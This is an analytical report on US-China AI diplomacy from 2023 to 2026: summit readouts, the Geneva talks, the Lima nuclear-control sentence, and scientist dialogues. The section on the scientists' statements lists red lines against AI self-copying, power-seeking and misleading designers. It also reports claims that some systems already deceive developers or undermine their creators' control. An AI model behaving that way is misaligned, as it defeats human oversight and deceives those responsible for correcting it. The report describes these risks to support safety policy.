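Both governments reported that there would be official talks on AI, which is good evidence that they had agreed on at least that much. The White House wanted the talks to cover the risks of advanced systems, while the Chinese text doesn't use "risk" or "safety" in connection with AI. Matt Sheehan, in the AI section of Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, calls the Chinese version "more vague". It is vaguer about the subject of the talks but firmer about the commitment to hold them. The Chinese version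 says the presidents "agreed" to hold talks, whereas the American version says only that they affirmed a need to be addressed through talks.

The difference mattered because a meeting about "AI" could also cover chips, so under the Chinese wording Beijing could raise its complaint about export controls and still be on topic. An American official could answer that the presidents had agreed to discuss safety, but only by citing a text that China had not accepted.

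The Chinese readout also includes an offer by Biden to strengthen cooperation on AI, which is not in the American readout. The offer was probably a paraphrase of something Biden said. In the White House's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China* (2023), Biden listed climate change, counternarcotics and AI among the challenges that "demand our joint efforts". Xi's opening remarks did not mention AI.

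### Behind fentanyl and the military

Biden ranked the results at a press conference that afternoon (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference*, 2023). First, the two governments were restarting cooperation against the trade in Chinese chemicals used to make fentanyl, which was killing large numbers of Americans. Second was renewed contact between the armed forces, which Biden called "critically important". Third, the two sides would "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues" in AI.

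The first two promises were also more detailed. The governments set up a working group on narcotics and named the military channels they would reopen, including the defence policy talks and maritime meetings that China had cancelled in August 2022. They named no channel for AI. The White House readout ends with a list of subjects for continuing consultations, which includes agriculture and disability issues but not AI.

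The next day, Sarah Beran, the China director at the National Security Council, told reporters that Biden had "just very briefly touched on AI as a transformative technology", according to Breaking Defense's *Still ways to go before mil-to-mil talks with China restart* (2023). She also conceded that the leaders had mostly agreed to begin discussions. The promise to resume military talks, which ranked above AI, could not take full effect at once because China had no defence minister for the American one to call.

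Beijing classified the AI talks differently. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023), Wang counted more than 20 results and listed the AI talks under global governance, alongside climate change. Military contacts and narcotics came under a separate heading for security and law enforcement. This suggests that Beijing did not see the talks as arms control, though a press summary is weak evidence of how a government will divide up the work. Cooperation on AI was also at an earlier stage than cooperation on climate, where the two countries already had special envoys and a joint text, the Sunnylands Statement.

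China wanted people to notice the promise to establish government talks on AI. Its state news agency, Xinhua, gave the promise a separate two-sentence dispatch, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

### The weapons pledge that never appeared

Some readers had expected much more from the meeting. On 11 November the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published an exclusive report by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*. Relying on two unnamed sources, the reporters wrote that the presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads.

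The claim spread quickly without new evidence. BNN Bloomberg (2023), for example, repeated it and cited the Post. Reporters with other sources heard of more modest plans. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) correctly predicted a formal channel for discussing AI. In *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, Bishop (2023) wrote that he had heard about a possible working group but "would be shocked" by a pledge. Semafor adds that, according to Bishop, Beijing wanted the group partly to complain about technology controls.

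Officials did not confirm the report when journalists asked about AI. The White House did not reply to Semafor. Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, gave no specifics but said China wanted to work with others on the risks of military AI. Matt Murray, the senior American official for APEC, did not expect an "agreement" on AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023).

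The simplest explanation is that no pledge was close to being ready. The sources may have described something one side hoped for, or a subject for later talks. The Post's article also wrongly states that advanced AI products would need federal certification under Biden's October measures, when the executive order required companies to report on their models. This mistake doesn't show that the sources were wrong about the summit, but it is a reason to be careful with the article's account of what governments had decided.

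The part about autonomous weapons was always the less likely of the two. Both armed forces already used autonomous drones, and Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution doubted that they would give them up just because AI controlled them. The United States was promoting voluntary norms instead of a ban. By the time of the summit, 45 other countries supported its Political Declaration on military AI, launched in February 2023, but China did not. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment explained that Beijing often objects to the word "responsible" in such texts because it considers the term political and imprecise.

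China has said that it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but it counts only weapons that operate without any human oversight and that nobody can shut off. Almost no weapon that an army would want fits that description, so China could support the ban and keep its drones. The two governments would have had to agree on which machines a joint pledge covered. The United States had also just voted for a UN resolution that only asked for a report and countries' views on autonomous weapons, while China abstained.

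A promise on nuclear weapons was more plausible. *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a New Scientist article, reported that the United States had committed itself in October 2022 to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. It also found little sign in Chinese expert writing of a rush to automate them. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, called such an agreement "the lowest-hanging fruit".

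An early version of the Political Declaration included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it. Bonnie Jenkins, the American official in charge of arms control, explained two days before the Woodside meeting that other governments considered AI and nuclear weapons "an area that requires much more discussion". The United States did not want the commitment to stop them from endorsing the rest of the declaration. If countries friendly to the United States hesitated over this wording, it is not surprising that China did not accept similar wording in a few days.

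JURIST's *California dispatch US-China relationship dominated APEC summit beset by multiple diplomatic policy* (2023) attributes the lack of a weapons agreement partly to Beijing's caution about limits on its nuclear arsenal. Keeping humans in control would not reduce either side's warhead count, so that caution explains China's position only if Beijing feared that one nuclear commitment would lead to demands for others. Past experience may also have mattered. Sheehan told Semafor that American diplomats had previously approached China about military AI and felt the Chinese side had not engaged seriously.

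American officials were still seeking a Chinese commitment on nuclear command in June 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). The two presidents made a statement on the subject that November. Sullivan described it as the first of its kind, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

### Dinner with company heads

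On the evening of 15 November, Xi attended a dinner with American business leaders in San Francisco, hosted by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the US-China Business Council. It was the main chance for executives to hear him that week, since he skipped the APEC CEO Summit, as ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* noted.

Raimondo, whose department was responsible for both the chip controls and the new AI Safety Institute, also spoke at the dinner. The National Committee's statement stresses "constructive communication" and a stable relationship, and does not mention AI. The omission is weak evidence about what was discussed, because hosts rarely publish their guests' conversations, but it does suggest that the organisers did not want to publicise AI safety.

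AI also came up elsewhere during the week. JURIST reports that leaders from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta stressed the importance of collaboration between the United States and China on AI. Business leaders from across the region issued a statement on AI through the APEC Business Advisory Council, an official body to which each member economy, including China and the United States, appoints three people. In *Embrace collaboration to tackle global challenges in equity, sustainability and trade* (2023), the council's chair, Dominic Ng, called for "well-designed guardrails" and promised several years of further work. The statement addressed AI more directly than the APEC leaders did, but it did not commit any developer to test a model or share information.

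### A mandate without a plan

Sheehan called the promise of AI talks a "modest deliverable". It was not legally binding and set no deadline, so either government could have delayed indefinitely. It was also narrower than the Bletchley Declaration, which at least described the dangers. But at Woodside the United States and China agreed to talk to each other, whereas at Bletchley they had only endorsed a text along with 26 other countries.

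The promise probably mattered most inside the two governments. Beran told reporters that a "signal from the very top" had been needed to reopen the military channels. The same was likely true of AI, particularly in China, where it would be risky for an official to raise a new subject with Americans without Xi's approval. After Woodside, diplomats on either side could cite the presidents' own words when proposing a date. The first meeting took place in Geneva the following May.

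The day after the meeting, the Washington Times (2023) reported that the plan's critics in Washington were warning that the Chinese government could not be trusted. This objection is stronger against an agreement that depends on China keeping its word than against a first conversation, in which the United States could decide what to reveal. ChinaTalk argued instead that Xi did not want serious cooperation and that "turning on and off working groups won't lead to meaningful breakthroughs".

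Isaac Kardon's part of the Carnegie commentary gives this view some support. Kardon describes a long pattern in which Beijing suspends military contacts to show displeasure and later offers to resume them as a concession. This pattern is a reason to expect interruptions, but it does not show that the meetings in between are useless. American officials also had doubts. On the call before the summit, one asked whether China wanted a lasting improvement or only a short-term one, and expected the question to remain open.

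Sheehan advised using the talks to learn how the other country regulates AI and to exchange good practice before trying to negotiate anything binding. He thought domestic rules would influence how companies build their models more than an international agreement would. His advice was sensible for a dialogue with so little groundwork, but following it depended on meeting the right Chinese officials. The CAC wrote China's AI rules and, according to Sheehan, led the drafting of the Global AI Governance Initiative, but the science ministry had gone to Bletchley. The two had different interests and expertise, and neither readout indicated which of them, if either, the Americans would meet.

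## The Geneva talks of 2024 and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons

On 14 May 2024, the two governments met in Geneva for the AI talks promised at Woodside. The Chinese delegation included people from the CAC and the science ministry, but its leader came from neither. The talks produced no agreement, and there was no second round before Biden left office. Six months after the Geneva talks, however, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on one sentence about nuclear weapons.

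### Who went to Geneva

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Chhabra was responsible for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024) called them mid-tier officials and noted that Center did not hold the rank of ambassador. The Commerce Department also took part.

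Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the meeting. His delegation included officials from the CAC, the ministries of science and industry, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Neither government listed a defence ministry among its participants. The Japan Times (2024) reported that roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours at a hotel.

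American officials kept public expectations low. Before the talks, one told reporters that the United States expected to discuss "the full range of risks" and wanted to raise its concerns about China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024). The official also said that the United States would not cooperate with China on frontier research and that American "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". This ruled out bargaining over the subject China most wanted to discuss.

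Nuclear weapons were another possible subject. On 2 May Paul Dean, a senior State Department official for arms control, had called the commitment to keep humans in control of them "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior". On 13 May a US spokesperson declined to confirm that the issue would have priority in Geneva, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*.

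### Two readouts and a later account

The governments published separate readouts the next day. The American readout records concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but gives no examples and does not mention export controls. Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino* reproduces the Chinese readout in Chinese and English. It records a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure in AI, with no mention of misuse. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, described the two readouts as hinting at tension between the governments.

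The subject of the meeting also differs between the readouts. In the American text it is "AI risk and safety". In the Chinese text it is the risks of AI, global governance and, translated literally, "other issues of concern to each side". The last phrase could cover chips, as could the Chinese wording after Woodside. China also repeated its position that the UN should lead on AI governance. The Americans wanted a global consensus on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, a phrase from the UN resolution they had led that March.

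Both governments called the talks constructive and tied them to what the presidents had agreed at Woodside. The Japan Times reported that officials on both sides stressed their wish to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer, although neither government's readout mentions nuclear weapons. The readouts also set no date for another meeting. Few observers had expected a decision or a joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

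Four people who attended have since given a gloomier account to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the American delegation had arrived with high hopes, despite what officials had told the press. By their account, the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back. The newspaper did not name the four, and they may all have been American, but the Chinese readout supports at least what they said about export controls.

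### Diplomats facing technology staff

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) attributes much of the failure to a mismatch of delegates. Singer writes that the two sides expected different conversations about AI. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

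This is more accurate about the heads of the delegations than about everyone in the room. The CAC attended, so the Americans did meet the agency that knew most about Chinese regulation. But a delegation's leader has a large say in how it spends its time, and Yang's department managed relations with the United States as a whole, where chips were a bigger dispute than AI safety. CAC staff could have explained how China tests a model before release, but they were probably not free to start a technical discussion that their leader did not want.

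The American choice may have caused difficulties too. Chhabra's job combined technology with national security, and the Commerce Department enforced the controls that China objected to. Chinese diplomats could reasonably see these officials as responsible for the restrictions as well as experts on safety, so it would have been odd for the diplomats not to mention chips.

Different delegates would have helped only if Beijing was willing to discuss extreme risks, and former American officials disagree about what it believed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Times that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought they expected less than Americans did from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and so regarded talk of loss of control as "a bit abstract".

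Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was so uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different goal.

Remler's evidence comes mainly from what the heads of Chinese AI laboratories were saying in 2026, whereas Sullivan was describing government officials, so both could be right. Six months before the Geneva talks, China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from AI, so its officials at least knew the argument. They may have found it less pressing than export controls, which were already hurting Chinese companies.

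### Why no second round took place

The governments did agree to meet again. Sullivan and Wang Yi held talks in the Beijing area on 27 and 28 August 2024, and the Chinese readout in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi* lists a second round of the AI dialogue, to be held "at an appropriate time". Biden had less than five months left in office, with an election due in November.

Sullivan's recollections suggest that Beijing was in no hurry. He believed that Xi and Wang were convinced, "at a conceptual level", that the two countries needed to cooperate on AI, but that their urgency was "considerably lower than ours" and they expected the process to take longer. Beijing would therefore have had little reason to rush into another meeting with an administration that might soon leave office, and even less once Donald Trump had won the election. Sullivan urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue,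 but found that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

In July, China ended discussions with the United States on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. It did not break off the AI dialogue, and a month later it agreed to a second round at "an appropriate time." That phrase allows a government to delay without refusing, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether China was stalling. The Americans, disappointed by the Geneva talks, may not have pressed hard for a second round.

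The dialogue also had little to keep it going between meetings. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that the two governments lack the "bureaucratic scaffolding" to develop agreements and carry them out. The paper is about the 2026 talks, but this argument applies at least as well to 2024. Neither Geneva readout mentions a working group or a regular schedule, so a second round probably needed a new political decision in both capitals.

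Trump's administration did not pursue the dialogue for more than a year. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called on governments to revive it, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*.

### The sentence agreed in Lima

Diplomats had more success with nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit and eleven days after Trump's election. The White House readout records their agreement on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Reaching it took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security.

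*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the same wording, except that the presidents "stressed" the need, whereas in the American text they "affirmed" it. Each government published its own text, so this was not formally a joint statement, but the thirteen words the texts share cannot be a coincidence. Sullivan also told reporters that the American readout would present the sentence as an agreement. The sentence is therefore much better evidence of a shared position than the two accounts of Woodside, which differed on what the AI talks were for.

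The Chinese readout left out the American readout's points on the risks of AI and its military use. Less than four hours later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted a second text, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both. In it, the presidents affirm the need to "deal with risks of AI systems" and make AI safer, and call for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. China's readout of the Woodside meeting had not connected AI with risk or safety. The call for prudence in military AI was less of a change, since China's Global AI Governance Initiative already included one.

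China had turned down a longer commitment on nuclear weapons ten weeks earlier. On 10 September, officials at a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which called for human control and involvement in "all actions" critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. China attended but did not sign, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). When a reporter in Lima asked how Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan would not speak for China but said the two countries now had an agreement that they did not have at Woodside, according to the White House transcript.

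Part of the answer may be that the Lima sentence covers only "the decision", which is one step in the use of a nuclear weapon, so its scope is much narrower than the Blueprint's. The Blueprint also dealt with many other military uses of AI, and China may have objected to those parts.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command is the chain of people and equipment that carries a warning of attack to a national leader and carries the leader's order to a weapon. In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars track the missile. Officers judge whether the warning is real, then brief the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president chooses from prepared options and confirms his or her identity with a code. Crews in silos, submarines or aircraft then check that the order is genuine and carry it out. A missile takes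 about half an hour to fly between continents, so the president might have only a few minutes to decide.

China publishes much less about its own system. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, controls the weapons. China has long promised not to use them first, and it traditionally kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which left time to check a warning. The Pentagon has reported that China is building early-warning systems so that it can fire back before incoming missiles land. If so, Chinese leaders will also have to decide within minutes whether to fire, based on information from computers.

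AI could enter at several points in this chain, and the Lima sentence deals with few of them.

| Stage | What AI could do | What could go wrong | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Separate real launches from false signals | A convincing false alarm | No |
| Analysis | Combine intelligence, estimate an opponent's intentions, track submarines and mobile missiles | AI mistakes an exercise for an attack, or the opponent fears a surprise strike on its weapons | No |
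| Advice | Draft and rank possible responses | A leader with no time to think accepts the first one | Only in requiring a person to make the final choice |
| Launch | Decide to fire, or carry out a person's order automatically | Weapons fire without a human decision, or against the wrong target | The decision, yes; carrying it out, no |

Errors have occurred in the stages before a launch decision. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. People still controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Lima statement says they should, but the danger was that they would believe the computer's false report.

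AI might make such mistakes less common, because a better program could recognise reflected sunlight. But people tend to trust a machine that is usually right, so an officer in Petrov's position might find it harder to overrule one. A complete ban on AI in warning systems would therefore have drawbacks as well as benefits, and neither government has proposed one.

American policy goes further than the Lima sentence. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use, which would cover much of the warning and advice in the table. The United States accepted less in Lima, presumably because China would not agree to more.

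The Lima sentence also does not define "human control". The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send launch orders if an attack had killed its leaders, and a modern version could do so without further human action. A government could argue that its leader had made the decision by switching the system on. Most people would consider that a breach, but the wording is ambiguous. The sentence does not mention AI, so it is broader than its reputation and applies equally to much simpler automation.

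### What the sentence was worth

Neither government was known to be planning anything that the Lima statement ruled out. Before the Geneva talks, the defence analyst Paul Scharre called human control over nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" in the Star Tribune's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. The United States had already made the promise on its own, and a national security memorandum in October 2024 made it an explicit prohibition for American agencies, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted. Outside experts had seen little sign that China wanted to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he did not believe there was "an imminent risk" of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI.

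Neither side can check that the other is complying, because whether a person makes the decision to use nuclear weapons depends on software and procedures inside some of the most secret facilities in each country. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an officer is free to overrule a computer.

Sullivan defended the sentence on other grounds. He argued that the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in those fields. "You need to start somewhere," he said. He was careful to call the sentence nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. In 2026 he described it as "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something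 on AI".

The Lima statement was the first of its kind that the two presidents had made together, and the first that China had made at all, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). It came after months in which Beijing had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks. It may also help people inside each government, since an officer who opposes handing a decision to a machine can now quote the president. That effect would be valuable but almost impossible to observe from outside.

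Statements about nuclear weapons have sometimes mattered even when they required nothing of the leaders who made them. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. But American and Soviet negotiators were already meeting regularly on arms control in 1985, whereas China had ended its nuclear risk talks with the United States four months before the Lima meeting. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that it was unclear whether the statement would lead to anything further. Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when reporters asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out.

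So far the sentence has been more useful as a precedent than as a safeguard. In May 2026 the CNAS commentary cited it to argue that Trump should discuss military AI with Xi. Two people in the industry told The Times that AI companies were advising the administration to seek similar narrow deals with Beijing instead of one sweeping agreement.

The two countries' presidents came closest to renewing the Lima statement in November 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). This wording is broader than the Lima sentence and does not mention nuclear weapons, though launching one would be a major military action.

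## Talks between companies and between scientists

Scholars, former officials and company staff from the two countries kept discussing AI risk while official talks lapsed between May 2024 and 2026. Some had begun well before their governments did. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* cites Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, which counted 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West.

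### Company staff in Geneva

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. Nobody announced the meetings, but the Financial Times reported them in January 2024. Most of what is publicly known comes from that report, which other outlets summarised.

The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the talks. It specialises in regions in conflict, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. They and the Western staff discussed misinformation, threats to social cohesion and the need for more spending on safety research, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024). They also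 discussed international standards for safety and alignment, and planned further meetings on how to make AI systems respect laws and social norms.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* quotes one participant, who argued that nobody could set such standards "without an agreement between this group of actors". But much of that group was missing, including ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend. The Western companies could have changed their own models after the talks, while the Chinese experts could mostly only advise. Tsinghua does have close ties to some start-ups. Tang Jie, for instance, is a professor there and chief scientist of the developer Zhipu AI.

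The governments knew about the meetings, but accounts differ on whether they backed them. Firstpost writes that the White House and British and Chinese officials supported the talks. Il Sole 24 Ore, working from the same report, says only that the organisers briefed them. The Chinese embassy in London expressed support for discussing AI governance in general. The three companies and Tsinghua declined to comment.

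Firstpost also reports that the talks contributed to a UN Security Council meeting on AI that July and to the Bletchley summit. It is hard to trace any sentence in the Bletchley Declaration to the Geneva talks, and the Declaration's main themes were already common among AI researchers.

In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke by video to a conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed research institute, and asked Chinese researchers to help make advanced AI safe. Elon Musk had visited China a few days earlier. He said afterwards that senior Chinese leaders had discussed the risks of AI with him and that China would start regulating it. The CAC had already published its draft rules on generative AI in April, before his visit.

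### The scientists' dialogues

Scientists have left a much fuller public record of their talks than companies have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Four professors convened the meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu. The participants have met four more times and signed a joint statement each time.

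| Meeting | Main worry | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Misuse by terrorists and loss of control | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, rapid shutdown procedures |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five specific dangers | Red lines that no AI system may cross, with access to world markets as the reward for enforcing them |
| Venice, September 2024 | A catastrophe for which no government is ready | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
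| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their developers | Compulsory safety checks, red lines that outsiders can verify, designs that are safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by criminals or terrorists | Legally required testing, delayed release where necessary, screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

The Ditchley signatories published their statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they warn that AI may pose an "existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every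 copy immediately. The signatories also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, a target that no leading company is known to have adopted.

Some newspapers presented this as a statement by Chinese academics attending Bletchley. *The actual statement*, a forum post that reproduces the text, points out that Bengio and other Western experts signed it too. The coverage also made the proposals sound more ambitious than they were. The South China Morning Post described a global regulator that could audit AI systems, but the signatories had asked for audits under national law and an "international coordination process".

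Even so, they went much further than the Declaration their governments endorsed the next day. Yao, Zhang and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had called for compulsory audits and shutdowns, but the text China endorsed included neither. Their signatures are therefore poor evidence of what Beijing would accept. But China later nominated Zeng to the panel advising Bengio's international report, which shows that prominent Chinese scientists could take this position in public without losing official favour.

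### Five red lines

The group's best-known proposal came from the Beijing meeting. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five red lines. An AI system should be unable to make copies or better versions of itself unless people have expressly agreed and take part. No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other four lines.

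To enforce this, governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. A country's access to world markets would depend on an international audit of its regulations. Tying market access to an audit would give governments a reason to comply, which the Hiroshima Code does not. It would also require the United States and China to accept outside judgement of their laws, which neither has offered to do.

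Three of the Beijing red lines are strict because they limit what a system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. Two years later in London, the scientists wrote that frontier models could already carry out cyberattacks that once took specialists weeks, and could exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Such a model probably crosses the Beijing line on cyberattacks, even if its developer guards it carefully. The group had already changed its approach in Shanghai, where it asked for red lines on actions that AI must never take. Those lines are easier to keep, but a regulator may learn of a breach only after the harm is done.

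The Beijing lines may have had some influence on governments, since they overlap considerably with the severe risks that ministers named in Seoul two months later. However, the ministers could also have drawn on Biden's executive order and the Hiroshima Code, which had listed several of the same dangers in 2023.

### From Venice to London

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the scientists' meeting in Venice, proposes that each country create an authority to detect AI incidents, and that these authorities write a global contingency plan for emergencies. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists the system is safe. The signatories wanted this because testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. They also asked states to treat AI safety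 as an area of cooperation separate from their wider rivalry, which is roughly what the official delegates in Geneva had failed to do that May.

The Shanghai meeting took place just before the World AI Conference of July 2025. The conference has become a hub for policy dialogues and side events, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, attended the meeting. The participants argued that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

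By April 2026 the group's main concern was misuse. The London signatories predicted that within a year people with very few resources would gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The full text, in Tsinghua University's *Preventing AI-Enabled Attacks from Causing Widespread Harm to Society* (2026, in Chinese and English), assigns the United States and China a particular responsibility to coordinate. It also calls for tests and delays required by a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". It gives special attention to models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall one after release.

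This choice of subject was good tactics as well as a response to events. Officials in both capitals fear hackers and terrorists, while the Chinese delegates in 2024, by several accounts, found loss of control abstract. Chinese scientists signed the London text even though it calls for more from Chinese companies than from most American ones, since Chinese developers release more of their best models openly.

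### Who signed, and who heard about it

The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* partly fill the gap in the Geneva company talks. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing red lines, but no one on that list worked for a leading American developer. Tang Jie of Zhipu and Sam Bowman of Anthropic both signed the Venice text, and in Shanghai Bowman signed alongside Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Nobody from OpenAI or Google appears on any list up to 2025.

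Signing commits only the person who signs, so Li's signature did not, for example, oblige ByteDance to test its models for self-copying. It does suggest that people with influence inside these companies take the dangers seriously enough to say so publicly.

The organisers also took their proposals to people in power. In Beijing the scientists spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the developer 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the co-organiser FAR.AI. It reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". As a co-organiser, FAR.AI may have described the meeting favourably, and the statement required nothing of the officials. After the Shanghai meeting the scientists again briefed senior officials and technology executives.

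Two of the Shanghai signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, worked at a research academy under China's industry ministry and held posts in the AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed trade body. People in such posts help write the standards Chinese companies follow, though they are not official negotiators. A proposal they support is more likely to be put into practice in China than one supported only by professors.

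### Security experts and one sentence on nuclear weapons

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. The organisers agreed to it after a session on AI at a forum in Beijing that July. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, recalls that trust was very low and that talk of an arms race worried the founders. They hoped two rivals could work out rules that other countries would later adopt, as had happened with nuclear weapons.

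Two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, have paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams usually met in other countries, and online during the pandemic. By January 2025 they had held 11 rounds, with mostly the same people each time. They discussed how AI might identify targets, whether its use would comply with international law, and how to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's development and use.

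The experts found early on that they defined basic terms differently, so they wrote a glossary, which they published in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped them "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge". Such a document could have helped the diplomats who met in Geneva that May, who had come expecting different conversations about AI.

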